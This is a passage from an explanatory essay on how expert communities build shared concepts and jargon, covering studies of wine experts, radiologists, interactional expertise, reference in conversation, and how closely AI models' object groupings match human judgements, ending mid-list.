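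Close readings like these show how a correction works, but not how much correction matters compared with practice alone. A community's way of seeing can also be wrong. Goodwin's second case is the 1992 trial of four Los Angeles police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating a motorist, Rodney King. The defence called a police sergeant, Charles Duke, who taught the jury to sort King's movements into aggressive and cooperative ones. He pointed at the screen, much as Ann had pointed into the pit, and said of the man lying on the ground that "the buttocks area has started to rise", which he counted as the start of aggression. Another expert divided the beating into "ten distinct uses of force", each with its own escalation and de-escalation. The jury acquitted the officers, though a second jury, in a federal trial, convicted two of the four of violating King's civil rights. An archaeologist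 can check a classification by digging further, and a radiologist can check one against a biopsy, but the courtroom provided no such check on Duke's categories. A jury might adopt them just because an expert had shown how to apply them.

### Wine and coffee

A teacher can point at visible things such as slopes and scans, but not at flavours. Wine experts often talk about flavours, and critics have long suspected that they are making it up. If training and talk give people shared concepts, wine experts should describe the same wine in the same words more often than other people do.

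In *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*, Croijmans and Majid (2016) tested 22 wine experts, 20 coffee experts and 21 novices, nearly all native speakers of Dutch. Each person smelled and tasted five red wines and five coffees and described them as precisely as possible. The wines differed from one another about as much as the coffees did, judging by how 20 other people arranged the drinks on a sheet of paper.

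The researchers wanted to know how codable the drinks were for each group. The idea comes from Brown and Lenneberg's work on colours in the 1950s. They found that some colours get short, quick names on which most people agree, and that people also remember those colours better. With wine, brevity turned out to be a poor sign of codability. The wine experts agreed most about the wines but also talked the longest, with 423 characters on average for the flavour of a wine, compared with 322 for novices and 223 for coffee experts. Croijmans and Majid therefore put more weight on agreement, which they measured with Simpson's index. In its usual form this is

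*D* = Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of answers and *n*ᵢ the number of people who gave answer *i*. It is the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same, so it runs from 0, when everyone says something different, to 1, when everyone says the same.

If we count only the first thing each person said, the wine experts scored 0.09 for the flavour of wine, the novices 0.05 and the coffee experts 0.04. For the smell of wine, the wine experts scored 0.09 and the novices 0.03. The coffee experts had no such advantage with coffee, scoring 0.03 for its flavour, which was no better than the novices and lower than the wine experts' 0.09.

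Even the wine experts' agreement is low. They would score 0.09 if seven of the 22 began with "fruit" and the other 15 each began with a different word. When Croijmans and Majid counted everything people said, the wine experts' advantage with wine disappeared. The experts may share a first impression and then pick out different details.

Agreement is also a flawed measure, because a group can agree by saying the same uninformative thing every time. The novices and wine experts called nearly all the coffees bitter or sour. The coffee experts gave different coffees different descriptions, like "sweet and chocolatey" or "fruity", in words close to specialists' published descriptions of them. The coffee experts agreed less with each other but told the coffees apart better. The wine experts said "fruit" about all five wines. A better test would be a reference game, in which one expert describes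 a wine and another tries to pick it out from five glasses. Croijmans and Majid suggest something similar. Earlier experiments of this kind gave mixed results. In one, novices who tried to match experts' descriptions to wines did no better than chance, while in another both novices and experts succeeded.

Expertise in flavour does not seem to help people name smells in general. In an earlier paper, *Odor naming is difficult, even for wine and coffee experts*, Croijmans and Majid gave wine experts, coffee experts and novices ten everyday odours, such as lemon, clove, leather and garlic. Each group named only five or six correctly on average, and neither group of experts agreed with one another more than the novices did. The 2016 paper reports the same comparison with the same statistics for agreement, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same experiment.

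### Tasting or talking?

Wine experts agreed more about wine than coffee experts did about coffee, even though both groups taste for a living and reported in a questionnaire that they paid equal attention to smells in daily life. Croijmans and Majid think the difference lies in how much people talk about each drink. Wine comes with tasting notes, menus and magazines. The researchers found at least ten subscription magazines about wine on Amazon and none about coffee, and six times as many web pages with English tasting notes for wine as for coffee. They conclude that experts need practice in putting flavours into words as well as in tasting.

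This is a reasonable guess, but the two professions in the experiment also differ in other ways. Coffee experts normally smell the dry grounds, then the crust that forms on the wet coffee, and then the drink, but in the experiment they smelled only the finished coffee. The coffee group also included baristas, roasters and brokers, who may describe coffee differently because of their jobs, while many of the wine experts may have had similar formal training. A convincing test would give two groups of beginners the same wines for several months and let only one group discuss them.

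Majid and Burenhult found in 2014 that the Jahai, hunter-gatherers on the Malay Peninsula, name odours as consistently as colours. The Jahai have about a dozen words for smells themselves rather than their sources, including one that covers the smells of bat droppings, smoke, ginger root and petroleum. But they learn these words as children, so they differ from Dutch sommeliers in much more than how often they talk about smell.

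*Uncovering the language of wine experts* (Croijmans, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2020) covered far more wines, using 73,329 reviews by 13 professional reviewers. The researchers trained a program on the reviews of 12 of them and had it predict the properties of the wines reviewed by the thirteenth, repeating this for each reviewer. If every reviewer had a private language, training on the other 12 would not have helped. The scores combine how often the program's answers were right with how many of the right answers it found. A perfect score is 100, and the baseline is the score for always giving the most common answer.

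| What the program guessed | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Colour (red, white or rosé) | 95.4 | 65.8 |
| Grape (30 varieties) | 57.1 | 14.0 |
| Origin (Old World or New World) | 61.5 | 56.0 |

The reviewers evidently share a vocabulary, but it is less clear that they share it because they taste the same things. They did not know the producer or price of the wines they tasted, but they may have known the grape or region. A reviewer who knows she is tasting a pinot noir may write what people usually write about pinot noir. Knowing the colour can have such an effect. In *The Color of Odors* (2001), Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu dyed a white wine red, and wine students described its smell in words usually used for red wine. Croijmans and colleagues removed colour words from the reviews before the program guessed the colour, but they do not mention removing grape names before it guessed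 the grape. All 13 reviewers used the words "merlot" and "riesling", so the program's score for grapes may partly reflect reviews that name the grape.

They also found 146 terms that every reviewer used more often than they occur in ordinary English. Only 34 of these are among the 244 terms on the "wine wheels", charts that many beginners use to learn how to describe wine. The reviewers seem to have learned much of their vocabulary from each other.

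### A vocabulary written by committee

Radiologists who read mammograms, X-ray pictures of the breast, standardized their concepts deliberately. In the 1980s they described the same finding in many different ways, and a surgeon could read a whole report without learning whether the patient needed a biopsy. The American College of Radiology responded with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), first published in 1993 and revised several times since.

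BI-RADS contains a lexicon and a scale. The lexicon gives radiologists a short list of words for each feature. In the current edition, a mass has an oval, round or irregular shape, and its edge may be, for example, circumscribed (sharply defined) or spiculated (with lines radiating from it, a worrying sign). Radiologists then use the scale to sort findings by how likely they are to be cancer, which guides what to do next. Category 3 means "probably benign", with at most a 2% chance of cancer, and normally leads to another scan in six months. Category 4 means "suspicious" and leads to a biopsy. Category 5 means that the chance of cancer is at least 95%.

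To find out whether radiologists do sort alike, researchers usually compute Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each word. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

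Suppose, with invented numbers, that two readers look at 100 masses, each calls ten of them spiculated, and they agree on 86. Only three of the masses are called spiculated by both readers. Because each says "not spiculated" 90% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the masses if they assigned the labels at random. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. If each reader had used each label half the time, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. Kappa thus depends on how common a finding is as well as on how consistently readers identify it, so comparing kappas across different sets of scans is risky. By a common but arbitrary convention, researchers call values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate and up to 0.80 substantial.

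Berg and colleagues (2000) asked five experienced readers, who had no special training in BI-RADS, to describe breast lesions with it. Kappa was 0.75 for the type of lesion, but only 0.40 for the edge of a mass, 0.28 for its shape, and 0.37 for the final category. On whether to act now or wait, all five agreed for just 47 of 86 lesions. When the readers looked at some of the mammograms again two months later, their average kappa with their own earlier categories was 0.60, so some of the disagreement comes from individual readers being inconsistent.

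A printed list had given these readers the same words, but they still sorted differently. In a second study, Berg and colleagues (2002) taught the system to doctors, who then agreed more with a panel of experienced readers. We would expect this from the case of Ann and Sue, where the phrase alone helped Sue little until someone showed her how to apply it.

### Can someone learn it all by talking?

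In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to speak its language fluently. They claim that someone can acquire the second without the first by spending enough time talking with the field's members. Reading is not enough in their view, because members learn from each other what matters, whose results to trust and which arguments are settled. A manager of scientists or a physicist whose speciality is a small part of a large project may need interactional expertise.

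Collins's best example was himself. Since the 1970s he had studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In 2006 he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered seven technical questions from another specialist. One question was whether a certain kind of detector could pick up a wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink without changing shape. Nine researchers in the field then read both sets of answers and tried to say which came from the physicist. Seven could not tell, and two chose Collins.

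This was a version of what Collins and Evans call the imitation game, after Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge who belongs to a group puts questions by computer to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to. Over many games they calculate

identification ratio = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all games

and count games in which the judge is unsure only in the bottom line. A ratio near 0 means that the pretenders pass. With Ribeiro and Hall, in *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006), they tried it on colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who see colours and talk about them. Pretending to see colours normally, the colour-blind players mostly passed. People with normal sight who pretended to be colour-blind did much worse, and so did people without perfect pitch who pretended to have it. Neither the colour-blind players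 nor those without perfect pitch had the sensation they were describing, but only the colour-blind ones had grown up with the talk.

One objection is that Collins learned from more than talk. He visited laboratories for decades, saw the equipment and has a body much like a physicist's. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger argued that people understand such talk partly through their own experience of moving about and handling things. Collins replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind and had hardly used her hands. She had learned a great deal from people who read to her, and she spoke fluently about things she could not see. Collins accepts that a community needs bodies to develop its language, but thinks that a single member needs only a minimal body to learn it. His critics answer that even Madeleine had a body and sensations.

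The tests are also limited to talk. A colour-blind man may discuss ripe tomatoes convincingly and still pick a green one, and Collins and Evans never claimed otherwise. In the terms used here, he shares the words and many of the inferences with other people, but not the sorting. The test with the physicists was also small, with only seven questions, and it relied on written answers.

Language models look like a good test case for Collins because they learn mostly from people's words. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that no computer would master human language until it took part in human society. Since then, models have become fluent enough to pass for human in some short conversations with strangers, although an expert asking about her own field is harder to fool. Collins admits in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge* (2024) that the progress has been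 startling, but he does not think that learning from the internet amounts to joining a community. A child is brought up among people before it learns from books, whereas developers first train a model on text and then try to correct its behaviour. He thinks this is why models state fabrications as fluently as facts. He leaves open the possibility that a system able to understand speech and recognise objects well enough might one day get something like a human upbringing.

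Collins gives an example from his own fieldwork of what he thinks text leaves out. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the search for gravitational waves, published a paper claiming that his detectors had responded to bursts of gamma rays from space. The paper looks like any other physics paper, but according to Collins, physicists in the field ignored it because they had stopped believing Weber's results years before. An outsider who read only the journals could not have known this, though a language model can now learn it from Collins's published account.

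## Why does efficient expert communication depend on shared concepts?

In *References in Conversations Between Experts and Novices*, Isaacs and Clark (1987) studied what happens when people who know a subject, in this case New York City, talk to people who don't. They gave 32 pairs of people the same 16 postcards of the city's landmarks. In each pair, one person, the director, had to tell the other, the matcher, what order to put the postcards in. In some pairs both people were New Yorkers, in some neither was, and in the rest only one was. Nobody told the participants who knew the city.

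After discussing only two postcards, people could tell New Yorkers from others 85% of the time, from what they said and not from their accents. In an exchange that Clark reprints in *Common ground*, a director describes the tenth card as "just one huge building pointed at the top, Citicorp Center", and the matcher asks whether the director is looking at it from the base. Using the name and describing the building itself makes the director sound like a New Yorker, since a stranger would have described the photograph. The matcher sounds like a stranger because he ignores the name and asks about the photograph.

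Speakers also used more names or more description depending on what their partner knew. A New Yorker's own knowledge of the buildings doesn't change with her partner, so it can't explain why she says "Citicorp Center" to one and describes a pointed roof to another. Mixed pairs could come to use the short names too, because the New Yorkers supplied them during the conversation and their partners picked them up. Isaacs and Clark report that this made referring more efficient, and Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark list the experiment among several in which pairs needed less and less talk to refer to the same items.

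The newcomers may have learned rather little. Someone who now calls the card with the pointed roof "Citicorp Center" has learned a label for a picture, but he might not recognize the building itself. Showing him a photograph of its street entrance would be a good way to test this.

People also adjust to strangers on the street. *Common ground* describes a student called Kingsbury who asked pedestrians in Boston for directions to Jordan Marsh, a nearby department store. When he asked in a local accent, he got brief directions. When he added that he was from out of town, or put on a rural Missouri accent, people mentioned more landmarks and explained how to recognise the store.

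Listeners also use shared knowledge to fill in what a speaker leaves out. Clark and Bangerter, in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, describe an experiment from the early 1980s in which a student showed people a photograph of Ronald Reagan, then the US president, beside his budget director, David Stockman. He asked, "You know who this man is, don't you?" The words fit either man, yet 80% answered "Reagan" and the rest asked which one he meant. When he asked instead whether they had any idea at all who this man was, nobody answered "Reagan". A fifth said "Stockman", and the others asked which man he meant. The first question could be so short because the student and his listeners could each assume that the other recognized Reagan.

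### When does a term pay for itself?

Suppose a radiologist can either describe a finding each time or teach her colleague a term for it. She could say "a hazy grey patch in the lung, through which one can still see the shadows of blood vessels", which takes 18 words, or "ground glass", which takes two. Call the length of the description *d*, the length of the term *t*, and the number of words it takes to teach the term *L*. After *n* uses, she has spent *nd* words if she always describes the finding and *L* + *nt* if she teaches the term first. The term has saved words once

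*n* > *L* / (*d* − *t*)

If *d* = 18, *t* = 2 and *L* = 40 (a made-up value), the right-hand side is 40/16, or 2.5, so the term becomes worthwhile at the third use.

| Uses | Words with the description | Words with the term, including teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 42 |
| 2 | 36 | 44 |
| 3 | 54 | 46 |
| 10 | 180 | 60 |

A term is therefore worth teaching only for things that keep coming up. This agrees with Lewis's view of conventions, which Clark and Bangerter summarise as solutions to a recurring coordination problem. If a radiologist sees an odd pattern once a year and her trainee leaves after two years, describing it both times takes fewer words than teaching the trainee a term for it.

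The people also have to stay. Every newcomer costs another 40 words, because what the old colleagues know is no help to someone who has just arrived. A trainee who hears "ground glass" 30 times during a six-month post saves the department 30 × 16 − 40 = 440 words. A visiting doctor who hears it twice in an afternoon costs it eight. For a whole department that uses the term *u* times a year and takes on *k* newcomers, the yearly saving is

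*u*(*d* − *t*) − *kL*

With 100 uses and five newcomers, the term saves 1,400 words over describing hazy patches each time, but with 40 newcomers it saves none. A convention keeps *k* low because a radiologist who learned the term in training doesn't have to be taught it again when she changes hospitals.

Counting words underestimates both *L* and *d*. The archaeology student who misunderstood "a change in slope" needed her professor to point at the dirt as well as say the phrase, and a radiology trainee needs to see scans. Those belong in *L*, though nobody would measure them in words. *d* can also be much larger than 18. *Common ground* points out that skiers share the feel of deep and hard-packed snow under their skis, and good pianists know how it feels to play well. Clark calls such experiences ineffable, and thinks that people who haven't had them can't understand them. In that case,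 no description, however long, could convey to an outsider what one skier can tell another in a word.

A term can replace instructions as well as descriptions. *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance* (Reagans, Burt and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a surgeon in a trauma unit who calls for the "massive transfusion protocol". The team then begins a transfusion with blood that is safe for any patient, without the surgeon listing the steps. If one nurse knows what the phrase means but not what her own part is, the surgeon has to stop and tell her during the emergency.

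### How much do teams save?

Reagans and colleagues measured how communication became more efficient in 93 teams of five strangers, who typed messages to each other online. Each person saw a different set of tangrams, and the team had to work out which figure they all had. Teams could play up to 15 rounds. Between the first round and the fifteenth, the median team went from about 100 messages to 35, from eight words per message to under five, and from nine minutes per round to just over one.

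These figures exaggerate the improvement somewhat. Only about one team in five finished all 15 rounds, and those teams were probably faster than most, so the figures compare their last round with every team's first. By the tenth round, which the median team reached, teams typically needed 41 messages and under two minutes, still a large drop.

The wording of the messages also changed. Early on, people wrote sentences about rabbit ears on top of a square head. Later a player might type only "priest, swimmer, kneeler, bunny, sitter", one label for each figure on the screen. Jargon, which Reagans and colleagues measure as the share of nouns, verbs and adjectives among all words, rose from about half to three quarters. An earlier analysis, *Team talk* (Burt and Reagans, 2022), had found the same shift away from everyday speech as teams gained experience. In the new paper, experience also had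 a larger effect on the growth of a shared language in teams with more jargon, and the shared language had a larger effect on their accuracy.

That result is less well supported than the drop in messages. The researchers acknowledge that they did not register their hypotheses in advance. Their measure also doesn't distinguish the use of shared terms from the omission of minor words. A team that stops typing "and" and "the" will score higher whether or not its members have agreed on any terms.

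### How finely should a vocabulary divide things?

The break-even sum deals with one term at a time. Speakers also have to divide a whole subject among their words. With more words they can be more precise, but they have more distinctions to keep track of. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) made this trade-off exact for colours in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*. They used the information bottleneck, a method from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing tells us about another. On their account, an efficient way of naming colours makes the following quantity as small as possible:

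*F* = *I*(*M*;*W*) − β × *I*(*W*;*U*)

*U* is the colour itself. *M* is what the speaker has in mind, a spread of probability over similar shades. *W* is the word she chooses. *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities.

*I*(*M*;*W*) is the complexity of the vocabulary, or how much a word depends on exactly what the speaker had in mind. It would be zero if people used the same word for every colour. Two words with a sharp border between them, each used half the time, give one bit. Four such words give two bits, and eight give three. *I*(*W*;*U*) is the accuracy, or how much a listener learns about the actual colour from hearing the word. β (beta) sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth.

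Accuracy can never exceed complexity, because a listener can't learn more about the colour from a word than the word conveys about the speaker's impression. If β is 1 or less, the accuracy gained from extra words never outweighs the added complexity, so the best vocabulary is a single word. As β rises above 1, the best vocabulary splits the colours into more and more categories. A computer can search for the best system for any β, and together these systems define the greatest accuracy people could achieve at each level of complexity.

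Zaslavsky and colleagues compared this limit with how people name colours. They used data from English and from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages named 330 colour chips. All the languages came close to the limit, and small differences in β accounted for much of the variation among them. Like real languages, the systems at the limit had blurred borders between colour categories and left some colours without a consistent name.

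The same theory seems to explain expert vocabularies in part. A radiologist talks about lungs all day and a mistake can be serious, so extra precision is worth more to her than to her patients, and the theory predicts that she will have more words for grey patches. But applying the theory requires knowing how often people have to talk about each thing and how alike the things are. For colours, researchers can use decades of measurements of how people see, whereas likeness between physics problems depends on who is looking, as the students who sorted them by inclined planes showed. The theory also leaves out the effort of learning, *L*. Its measure of complexity counts how many distinctions the words carry, and it treats a distinction that takes an afternoon to learn the same as one that takes five years.

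Experts also need to be accurate about different things. A radiologist wants to tell a surgeon what to do next, so the exact shade of grey on a scan matters only if it affects that. *U* can be anything in the mathematics, so it could stand for the biopsy result or the right treatment. The best vocabulary might then group patches that look quite different but need the same treatment. The chess master's chunks and the critics' wine terms would each need their own *U*. The result for colours makes it plausible that expert terms follow the same trade-off, but it isn't evidence that any profession's vocabulary is close to the limit.

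### The price of jargon

As a group's terms come to suit its members better, they may become less useful with anyone else. Healey (1997), in *Expertise or Expert-ese?*, tested how quickly this happens. Forty-eight students worked in pairs, and one student in each pair described a marked box in a maze so that the other could find it. Some descriptions picked out shapes in the particular maze, such as two double boxes on the right. Others traced a route, and others used a grid that could fit any maze, as in "second row down and fourth from the left". Each student did five two-minute rounds, each with a new partner from the same group of eight. With practice, the students used more grid descriptions and fewer shape descriptions.

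In the sixth round, half the pairs came from a single group and half mixed two groups. The students did not know that there were groups, and they had all had the same practice. Yet the two kinds of pair talked differently, and the mixed pairs' balance of shapes and grids was statistically no different from that of beginners in the first round. Skill at mazes alone can't explain the difference, because it should have made both kinds of pair talk alike. Ten minutes of shared history had been enough to change how members of a group talked to each other.

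The mixed pairs completed as many mazes as the others, though, and made no more mistakes. Healey had only 12 pairs of each sort, so he could easily have missed a small difference, but the students evidently coped. They sat face to face and could ask each other questions, which is harder for people who get jargon in writing. ExpertFile's *Workplace jargon hurts employee morale, collaboration, study finds* describes a study in which nearly 2,000 people imagined that they had just started a job and received an email with important directions. Half got a version full of terms such as "EFT" payments, and the other half got it in plainer language. The study found that jargon hurt morale and collaboration, but real recruits can ask a colleague what EFT means, so the imagined scenario may overstate the harm.

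Experts could avoid much of this by using jargon only with people who know it, and people are fairly good at guessing what others know. *Common ground* describes studies by Fussell and Krauss in which students at Columbia University looked at pictures of 15 public figures and estimated how many of their fellow students could name each one. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual results, where 1 would be perfect. For example, they expected nearly everyone to recognise Woody Allen (93% did) and few to recognise the financier Carl Icahn (7% did).

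A correlation shows only that people ranked the faces correctly, which they can do while still guessing too high. About half the students could name General Alexander Haig, and those who could thought him much easier to identify than the others did. The mistake is understandable, because knowing something is some evidence that people like you know it too, and often you have little else to go on. But a specialist works mostly with other specialists. If people form their expectations of strangers from past partners, as in the model by Hawkins and colleagues, she will overestimate what everyone else knows.

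Expertise can make it harder to imagine what a task is like for a beginner. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would need for a task such as using a mobile phone, which was still an unfamiliar device. The most experienced people made the worst predictions because they underestimated the time, and Hinds's attempts to correct this bias did little to help them.

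Experts from two fields face a similar problem when they communicate with each other. Vilhena, Foster and colleagues (2014) measured it in *Finding Cultural Holes* by comparing how often different sciences use each phrase in their papers. They imagine a code that gives a field's common phrases short signals and its rare phrases long ones, then calculate how efficiently it would encode another field's papers. Suppose one field uses three phrases a half, a quarter and a quarter of the time. Its best code needs 1.5 bits per phrase on average. If a neighbouring field uses the same phrases a quarter, a quarter and a half of the time, the neighbour's code would need 1.75 bits per phrase for the first field's papers, an efficiency of 1.5/1.75, or 86%. By this measure, jargon divides the ecological sciences into many small groups, while communication across the social sciences is relatively easy.

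You can't tell by counting phrases when two fields use the same phrase for different concepts. Clark's example in *Common ground* is "fruit", which to most people means something sweet and fleshy to eat, and to botanists the ripened ovary of a plant, edible or not. Even two botanists have to know which meaning they are using before they discuss a tomato.

Patients can also misunderstand doctors who use familiar words. For *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) surveyed 215 adults at the Minnesota State Fair. They found that 96% knew that a negative cancer screening meant they did not have cancer, but only 67% knew that positive lymph nodes meant the cancer had spread, and only 21% understood that an "impressive" chest X-ray is generally bad news. Fairgoers are not a random sample of patients, and a worried patient might listen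 more carefully or have a doctor who explains. But none of these words sounds like jargon. A patient who hears "consolidation" will probably ask what it means, while one who hears that her X-ray is "impressive" may assume the news is good and not ask.

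## Do AI systems group things the way people and experts do?

A language model can use the word "bird" fluently and still not group animals as people do. To test for this, researchers give people and models the same items, ask which ones belong together and compare the answers. So far they have mostly studied how non-experts group everyday objects, and the results are clearer for them than for experts.

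### Suit, flamingo, car

In the odd-one-out task, a person or a model gets three items and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), a paper on how to analyse such choices, uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Picking the flamingo means judging the suit and the car to be the most similar pair. Guessing gives the right answer one time in three. The task doesn't require naming the items or rating them on a scale, and the third item provides a context for comparing the other two, so a suit and a car seem alike next to a flamingo but not next to a tie.

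The largest set of human answers covers 1,854 objects from a picture database called THINGS. These objects form about 1.06 billion triplets. Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million usable choices from 12,340 people online, which is less than half a percent of the total, so researchers have to predict the rest.

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced a way to do this. It gives each object a list of numbers, called dimensions, none of them negative and most of them zero. Nobody decides beforehand what the dimensions mean. A computer adjusts the numbers until they predict people's choices, and people then look at the objects with the highest values and label the dimension "animal-related", say, or "metallic". To get the similarity *S* of two objects, the computer multiplies their values on each dimension and adds up the results. The chance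 that people pair *i* with *j* and leave out *k* is then

P(*i* with *j*) = exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suit and the car both score 1 on "man-made", the flamingo scores 2 on "animal-related", and all other values are zero. The suit and the car then have a similarity of 1, and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0. The model predicts that a person will leave out the flamingo with a probability of 2.72 / (2.72 + 1 + 1), or 58%.

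People often disagree about such triplets. If 67 of 100 people pick the flamingo, a program that always answers "flamingo" is right 67% of the time, and no program can do better. This limit, called the noise ceiling, is about 67% for the THINGS choices, so a program that predicts 62% of them is close to the limit.

### Comparing two lists

Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues described in 2008, compares how two people or systems represent the same set of items. The researcher measures how similar every pair of items is in each representation, then correlates the two sets of measurements. Researchers can therefore compare a brain with a neural network, or a physicist with a language model, without knowing which part of one corresponds to which part of the other.

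Of four physics problems, A and B involve inclined planes, while C and D involve springs. Conservation of energy solves A and C, and Newton's second law solves B and D. Experts pair A with C and B with D, as the doctoral students in the physics sorting study would have done, while novices pair A with B and C with D. The last column gives invented similarity scores for a model.

| Pair | Experts | Novices | Model |
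|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B and D | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

The experts' and novices' lists both average 1/3. To correlate them, we subtract 1/3 from every entry, multiply the two results for each pair of problems, and add up the products, which gives −2/3. We then divide by 4/3, the sum of the squared differences from the average for each list, to get a correlation of −0.5. It isn't −1 because the two groups agree that A does not go with D, nor B with C.

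The model's list correlates at 0.82 with the experts' and at 0 with the novices', so its grouping is closer to the experts'. But four problems are too few to conclude much, because there are only three ways to split them into two pairs. A program that pairs them at random has a one in three chance of matching the experts perfectly.

### Do models see the same objects as alike?

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the THINGS triplets to two models. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the pictures. ChatGPT-3.5 could not take images, so it received the objects' names with short definitions. They collected 4.7 million choices from each model and fitted dimensions to them, as others had done for people. They then used each set of dimensions to predict choices left out of the fitting.

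| Whose choices | Predicted correctly | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% |

These figures measure how well each party's own dimensions predict its own choices, not how much models and people agree. They show that a short list of properties can mostly capture the pattern in the models' choices.

The dimensions themselves are more informative about agreement. Of the 66 dimensions for each model, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, which is a lenient threshold. The equal totals are not evidence of agreement, because Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions per model to match the number for people. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics. The models often divided things more finely than people did, with ChatGPT separating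 livestock from wild animals and frozen treats from hot drinks.

Only people had dimensions for "red", "white" and "black". ChatGPT's lack of them is unsurprising, since it was given only definitions. Gemini was given the pictures and still had no dimension for red or black, although it had some for shape and texture. Both models are now several generations old. Du and colleagues also tested GPT-4, on only 2,171 triplets, and found that it still differed noticeably from people.

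In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) asked whether people and a network that make the same choices make them for the same reasons. They used VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It can't answer questions, so they used its activations for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects to compute which two of any three were closest. The network's similarities correlated with people's at 0.55.

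Mahner and colleagues then fitted dimensions to both sets of choices. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each was mainly visual, like "round" or "green", or mainly about meaning, like "food-related". Most of the dimensions from people were about meaning. Many more of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed, and four other networks showed the same tendency. It was weaker in CLIP, which learns from pictures with their captions, than in the others.

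Even dimensions that seemed to match differed in detail. One looked animal-related, but the network gave some animals very low values on it and gave high values to cages and mesh, perhaps because cages and animals often appear in the same photographs. Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones drove a choice. In many triplets, the network and people had picked the same object for different reasons, and these cases count as agreement in a single correlation.

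### Robins and penguins

People agree that robins and penguins are both birds, but they consider the robin a better example. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models capture both judgements. They digitised ratings from 1970s psychology experiments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the embeddings and activations of more than 40 models.

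To compare categories, the researchers used a program to sort each model's items into as many clusters as people had categories. They scored the overlap with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer, and their size made little difference. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million adjustable numbers, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Even simple word embeddings from a decade earlier did about as well as recent models. Grouping a robin with a penguin rather than a chair seems to require little more than knowing which words tend to occur together.

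The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category name (for example, "robin" to "bird") and correlated this with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and reached 0.38 for BERT.

This assumes that a model which knows that robins are typical birds will store the fact as closeness between two words. It might store it another way and still answer questions about it sensibly. Du and colleagues found that the method of measurement can matter a great deal. When they asked Qwen2-VL to pick the odd one out, the similarities derived from its choices correlated with people's at 0.70, but those computed from its internal numbers correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which takes only text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations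 from language prediction* (2025) also reached a more favourable conclusion. It examined the representations that models compute while inferring a concept from context, and these predicted people's similarity judgements well. Shani and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about word embeddings but weaker evidence that the models don't know what a typical bird is. Shani and colleagues also needed access to the models' internal numbers, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

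They also claim that models compress more aggressively than people, who keep "inefficient" categories full of nuance. Their measure adds the bits needed to specify a category to the spread of the items within it, and the models' clusters beat the human categories every time. But the clustering program looks for the groups with the least spread in the model's embeddings, so almost any grouping that people made for another purpose would do worse. Human categories may therefore seem inefficient mostly because of how efficiency was measured. When Zaslavsky and colleagues judged colour words by how people see colours, they found that human categories were close to the best possible.

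### Training models on people's judgements

Making vision models bigger does not seem to bring their groupings closer to people's. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that size and architecture had almost no effect, while the training images and task mattered much more. The models represented food and animals well but not, for example, royal or sports-related objects.

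A more direct approach is to train models on human choices. The 4.7 million THINGS choices are few by the standards of machine learning, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used them to produce more:

1. They adjusted an existing vision model, the "teacher", until it predicted people's choices on THINGS. It got 61.7% right, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.
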